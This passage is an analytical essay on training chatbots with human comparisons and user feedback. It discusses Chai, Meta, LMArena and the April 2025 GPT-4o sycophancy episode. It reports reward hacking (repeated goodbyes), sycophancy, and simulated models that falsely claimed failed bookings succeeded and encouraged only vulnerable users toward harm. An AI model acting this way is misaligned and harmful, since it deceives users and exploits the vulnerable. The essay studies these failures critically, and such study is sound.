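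The two claims are compatible if the first means only that the method accepts feedback from anyone. Even then, its neutrality is limited, because developers have to write instructions, decide which raters to keep, and combine the raters' answers, and each step can favour some views over others.

Ouyang and colleagues examined part of this problem. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of particular people. The researchers acknowledged that they knew less about wider groups of users, or about requests on which people disagree. They also cited Gabriel's paper, so they knew of a discussion that draws on Sen. Most of their requests came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors did most of the judging, so the main results cannot show whether the people who sent the requests were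 better off with the answers.

Lambert and colleagues trace a longer list of inherited premises. They distinguish assumptions, which older theories state openly, from presumptions, which practitioners rely on without stating them. The assumptions are:

- People have preferences and goals.
- All of these can be measured.
- A higher reward means better behaviour.
- An optimal solution exists.

The presumptions are:

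- A limited amount of data is enough to find that solution in a complex environment.
- Changes in people's preferences do not undermine the method.
- Choices between pairs can serve as a basis for human values.
- One model can represent many people by aggregating their preferences.
- The only preferences in the model come from the data collected for it.
- Training extracts people's preferences uniformly.

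Many of these premises are reasonable for an engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible, because success is clearly defined. They are more doubtful for conversation. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may carry over biases from the text it learned from. Training may also give a comparison of medical advice the same weight as a comparison of recipes. Lambert and colleagues' list is useful for finding things to test, but it does not measure how much harm any of these premises does.

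Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the idea that preferences adequately capture what people value. Someone choosing between a frank answer and a kind one may care about both honesty and kindness without having a fixed rate for trading them off. Giving each answer a single score forces a ranking anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such scores for narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade, but propose that general assistants instead follow standards for a good assistant agreed on by the people affected.

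This proposal would replace the question "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer better meets the standard?" Many raters already answer something like the second question, using a standard that a company wrote. The proposal would therefore change who sets the standard more than it would change the raters' work, and the hard part would be agreeing on the standard.

Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and reported that 82% used preferences to represent values. They also reported that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91% did not say which group's values a system should follow.

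Some of these figures are not very reliable. Smart and colleagues scored the papers themselves and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, 0.22 on whether it defines values at all, and 0.13 on whether it treats values as fixed or changeable. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly every paper falls into the same category, and the scorers gave the same answer about definitions 75% of the time. Still, the 79% figure depends a good deal on who scored the papers.

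Smart and colleagues also chose papers in a way that favours their result. They looked only at work that cited four well-known papers on training with human feedback, including Christiano's and Ouyang's, and such work would tend to use preferences. Their scoring form also asked whether values were "revealed preferences" or "prescribed principles", with no separate category for stated preferences. The review is good evidence that researchers in this area seldom explain what they mean by values, but it does not show that they took their assumptions from economics.

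### A training signal or a theory of value

Engineers can answer many of these criticisms by saying that comparisons are a practical way to train a model and were never meant as a theory of what is good for people. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Stiennon and colleagues wanted something better than ROUGE, a standard automatic measure based on how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. People preferred summaries from models trained on comparisons to summaries from models trained on ROUGE.

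Some results support this defence by a standard that most users would share, without relying on raters' overall preferences. In tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of truthfulness, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

The defence is weaker when the only evidence of success is more human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to judge a model with the same raters who trained it, because a high score may show only that the model has learned what those raters reward, as their copying model did. Stiennon and colleagues found a milder problem. Their model wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered its win rate against human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

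A company's claims about the finished product also matter. A summariser trained on comparisons needs only rough agreement about what makes a good summary. A company that says its chatbot reflects human values is making a claim about whose values those are and why the score represents them, so it can't defend the method as merely a convenient training signal.

### Written principles and AI raters

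Developers have partly replaced human comparisons with written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human judgments of helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness, using a list of principles. Outsiders can read and criticise these principles more easily than thousands of raters' picks.

The comparison often stays the same when a language model replaces the human rater. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives a language model a conversation and two possible replies, and asks which reply better fits a named principle, regardless of their other qualities. The model may answer only "A" or "B". Its choice shows how it applies the principle, but there is no human chooser whose preference it could reveal or whose welfare it could serve.

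*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises both preference data and written principles. Preference data cannot show whether someone puts work before family out of ambition or under pressure from others. Written principles leave too much to the model's interpretation and need patching whenever vague wording fails in a new situation. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority for using one among themselves. The paper calls for systems that represent people's values together with the reasons behind them, but acknowledges that this alternative is still mostly theoretical. Ryan Lowe, one of its lead authors, was also a primary author of the InstructGPT paper.

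Smart and colleagues worry that replacing human raters will make it harder for people to contest the values that developers build into AI systems. Several papers in their review justify the replacement by describing people as expensive, slow or unreliable judges of their own preferences. Harsanyi also distrusted people's choices, but he proposed asking what the same people would choose with better information, whereas some of the reviewed papers ask another language model.

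## Training chatbots on feedback from their users

Some companies train chatbots with rewards based on how users behave, such as whether they give a thumbs-up or a heart, talk for longer or return the next day. Web companies had long used such behaviour to measure their products.

### From a reaction to a reward

Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter, reads the answer and presses the thumbs-up. The developer stores the conversation with a label of 1 and gives answers without a thumbs-up a label of 0. The developer then trains a reward model to score each answer. Substituting this score for the gap between two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula gives p, the predicted probability of a thumbs-up.

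During training, the penalty is −log p if the user pressed the button and −log(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability of a press. For an answer with a score of 2, p is 0.88, so the penalty is 0.13 with a press and 2.13 without one. This is logistic regression, which YouTube's engineers had adapted to predict watch time. Once the reward model is trained, the developer can have the chatbot write several answers and send only the highest-scoring one, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

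A paid rater compares two answers, but a user normally sees only one and decides whether to react, so a thumbs-up doesn't show which other answer it was better than. If users often press a heart after saying goodbye but rarely after asking about tax, the reward model will score farewells above tax advice, even though no user chose between them.

A thumbs-up is close to a stated preference, because the button asks for an opinion. Conversation length and return visits are implicit feedback.

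### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that the most important property of such a bot is being engaging. They assumed that people who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often.

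The main label came from conversation length. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight got a label of 1 and the last two a label of 0. A reply that ended the conversation by solving the user's problem would therefore count as a failure.

The researchers did not change the language model. It wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. With a reward model trained on 12 million replies, conversations were 51% longer than without one. Slowing the replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, so the metric depended on more than what the bot wrote.

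A separate 30-day A/B test compared three reward models with no reward model. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of replies users replaced | Change in users retained at day 30 |
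|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model designed to lengthen conversations produced the longest ones but the smallest gain in retention. The model designed to favor replies that users accept barely lengthened conversations, but its gain in retention was about twice as large. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. According to the paper's summary, longer conversations translate into higher retention, but this test does not support that claim.

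Other evidence suggests that conversation length and return visits can conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined use of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations came back less often than average, and the 10% who came back most often had shorter conversations. These are only correlations, but a designer who wanted more engagement would still have to decide whether to aim for longer conversations or more return visits.

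Irvine and colleagues modelled their procedure on InstructGPT. They cite Gabriel's 2020 paper among works supporting the use of human feedback, but don't discuss its objections to relying on revealed preferences.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. When the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up reactions was linked to 5% higher odds.

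The researchers used a million examples, of which a tenth had hearts. They combined the new reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on comparisons by paid annotators. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. They then tested three weights for hearts on live users, with at least a million requests for each version:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
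|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised hearts by 28%, or 280 more per million replies. The test gives no direct evidence of what users thought of the replies they did not mark. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the 28% gain also lost 16% of its helpfulness score, although the paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety were maintained. Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1.

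The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the developer did not intend. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had typed gibberish or just "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Chai and Meta both described their signal as a guide to what users like, but Chai's reward favoured replies that kept the conversation going, while Meta's favoured replies that ended it.

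Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

Meta's paper documents a direct path from engagement metrics to reward models. Han and colleagues say they drew inspiration from recommender systems, and they cite Covington's YouTube paper and Facebook's recommendation model. They cite no work in economics.

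### Public votes at LMArena

Users can supply paired comparisons too. On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and publishes a ranking. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

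These votes fit the choice assumption better than hearts do, because visitors see both options and write the requests themselves. But a visitor may only be testing the models with a riddle, and the ranking represents only the people who vote. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that developers can tune their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

A more serious criticism, made in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), is that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Publishing only the best score breaks the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the results are an unbiased sample.

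Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 31 points too high on average, even if every voter is honest. In the critique's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Its researchers also entered models on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage by submitting several identical or nearly identical versions.

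The ranking affected how companies trained their models. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on comparisons that ChatGPT showed its users millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LMArena. Some employees warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

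### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that it was sycophantic, meaning it told them what they wanted to hear. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

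OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account published on 2 May, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

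Adding a signal can have this effect even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The main signal scores frankness higher in both rows, but training would favour flattery in the second. OpenAI was cautious about the cause, saying that each change had looked beneficial by itself and that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had sometimes made sycophancy worse.

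Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests checked for it. The company chose to release the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

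Users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Microsoft's experimenters had turned to return visits as a metric after the Bing bug, but OpenAI's faulty version did better on that metric too.

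In this episode the testers' hunch was right, whereas in the usual story about A/B tests, customers' behaviour proves an executive's hunch wrong. But this is one case, and companies seldom publish post-mortems of hunches that turn out wrong, so it is a reason to investigate such doubts but not to follow them every time.

Users liked the update in the test but hated it a few days later. One possible reason for the difference is that the people who complained in public weren't typical users. Another is that praise is only worth having if the chatbot withholds it from bad ideas. A user rating one answer can't tell whether the chatbot would have praised anything, but thousands of users can find out by comparing their answers online.

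OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some updates on volunteers first. It kept using user feedback but planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The version it restored also had the problem, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

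*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two sycophancy tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on one, which mostly measures agreement with users' factual claims, and the least on the other, which partly concerns whether a model tells people that they behaved badly. A company that trains its model to pass one test may therefore miss other forms of sycophancy.

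### Models that single out vulnerable users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations that training on users' ratings could produce behaviour worse than flattery, including manipulation and deception (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, over repeated rounds with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The method is named after the psychologists whose account of gains and losses, part of behavioural economics, inspired it.

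In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed. The user could not see the failure, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rated it well if it agreed, so it learned to encourage them.

Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to this kind of influence. The model learned to recognise those users from what they had revealed about themselves and to encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A calculation with invented approval rates shows why the training leads there:

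| How the chatbot responds | Approval among the vulnerable 2% | Approval among the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting gives the highest average, and an A/B test would record it as a one-point improvement. The aggregation assumption hides the harm, because the average looks the same whether many people are slightly happier or a few like the dangerous advice they get.

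Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training.

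These results show that such training can produce harmful behaviour, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers designed the settings so that harmful behaviour would be rewarded, and they describe the simulated feedback in one of them as unrealistic. They simulated the users because running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

Later evidence from real conversations is similar but milder. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that did not reflect their own values. The most common problem was distorted beliefs, with severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Such problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set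 of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some users sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". For these users, at least, the thumbs-up was a poor guide to what they would later think. The study does not show that training on feedback caused the behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to someone else on some decisions.

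### What companies say they want

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do, and that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But it also said that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

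That last step relies on the welfare assumption, and the reasoning is much like Bing's. The reasoning is somewhat persuasive, because people can easily try another chatbot and many pay for this one. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations is harder to leave than a search engine, and people may return to it out of loneliness or habit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions in a summary that such links do not show cause. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use the chatbot more.

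OpenAI treated users' return to ChatGPT as a target as well as a sign of usefulness. According to the New York Times, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff in October 2025 that the newer and safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December, according to the Wall Street Journal, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should top rankings such as LMArena. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems so that the model can be warm without being overly agreeable.

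By then families of users who had died by suicide or become delusional were suing OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI and others say it is not yet clear to what extent the chatbot causes such illness.

Growth has remained a public measure of success. The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders told investors in early 2026 that growth had recovered thanks to updates that brought a warmer personality and better performance at work tasks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) says adoption is "deepening" when people use ChatGPT more often and for more tasks. In November, an OpenAI executive put weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

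The August statement may still have been sincere, since a company can want people to finish their tasks quickly and also want them back the next day. Outsiders can count weekly users, but they have no comparable figure for how many people did what they came to do.

### The case for asking users

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and so reward what the researchers want. Users bring their own problems and live with the results. An annotator judging a letter to a landlord can check that it is polite and clear, but only the tenant finds out whether the boiler gets fixed. Users also notice faults that the guidelines don't mention, and there are far more users than any company could hire as annotators.

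Users are often good judges of failure. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and at Chai, predicting which replies users would reject improved retention more than predicting which would prolong the conversation. Developers can also use complaints without turning them into rewards. When OpenAI released a new default model in May 2026, it tested the model on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It reported 37% fewer inaccurate claims than with the previous model, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI used the flags to choose test conversations and judged the answers' accuracy by something other than user approval.

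Training without user feedback can also be criticized as paternalistic, since it lets a company overrule what its customers say they like. Some people do not object to sycophancy when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined Reddit discussions and found that sycophancy could be harmful, harmless, or even beneficial. Other users had found ways to word their requests to reduce it.

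The case for training on user feedback is strongest when users can check the result before rating it, as with code they can run. It is weaker for advice, because someone who asks whether to leave a job will rate the answer months before knowing how the decision turned out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice has become the most common use of ChatGPT, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%.

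### When the chatbot changes what the user wants

Recording what shoppers buy does not change their tastes, but a chatbot trained on users' reactions can raise its score either by giving people what they want or by leading them to want what it gives. The training rewards both equally. Recommender systems have the same problem, but they mostly choose among things that other people made, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person, can draw on what that person said last month, and can answer their doubts. User feedback is attractive mainly because the rater is the person being served, but this also exposes the feedback to the chatbot's influence. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, and so cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. It often can adapt to the weaknesses of a user.

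Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on people who are writing their first novel. One version criticises their chapters frankly and the other praises them. These invented figures show how often the writers would give each kind of answer a thumbs-up:

| | Frank criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| All writers, first day | 70% | 60% |
| After a month of criticism | 70% | 60% |
| After a month of praise | 30% | 90% |

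At the end of the month, the company compares the criticised group's approval of criticism, 70%, with the praised group's approval of praise, 90%. Praise scores higher, although every writer preferred criticism at the start. The random split shows that the chatbot caused the difference, but it did so partly by changing the standard that the writers used to judge it. If the company trains the next version on this month's ratings, it will train on tastes that the current one created.

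The stability assumption would rule out changes in users' preferences. Without it, the ratings cannot establish which version is better. Users' preferences on the first day are not necessarily the right ones, since people can learn to value criticism they once disliked. Someone has to decide which changes count as learning, because thumbs-up ratings do not show this.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and Sam Altman restored it for paying subscribers. One user told Altman that users' strong bonds with the model should count as a measure of success. OpenAI later announced that it would retire the model for good in February 2026, when 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026). The users who protested were sincere and consistently chose GPT-4o, so by the usual tests of revealed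 preference they preferred it. But records of their use can't show whether they found something valuable that the newer models lacked or whether months of agreeable conversation made them want more of it.

A developer could at least measure whether preferences had shifted by borrowing the method that Google's advertising team used to detect ads blindness. After the month, it would give both groups of writers the same mixture of praise and criticism and compare their ratings. A difference would show that the chatbot had changed what the writers liked. The developer would need other evidence, such as whether the novels improved, to find out whether the change had done them any good.
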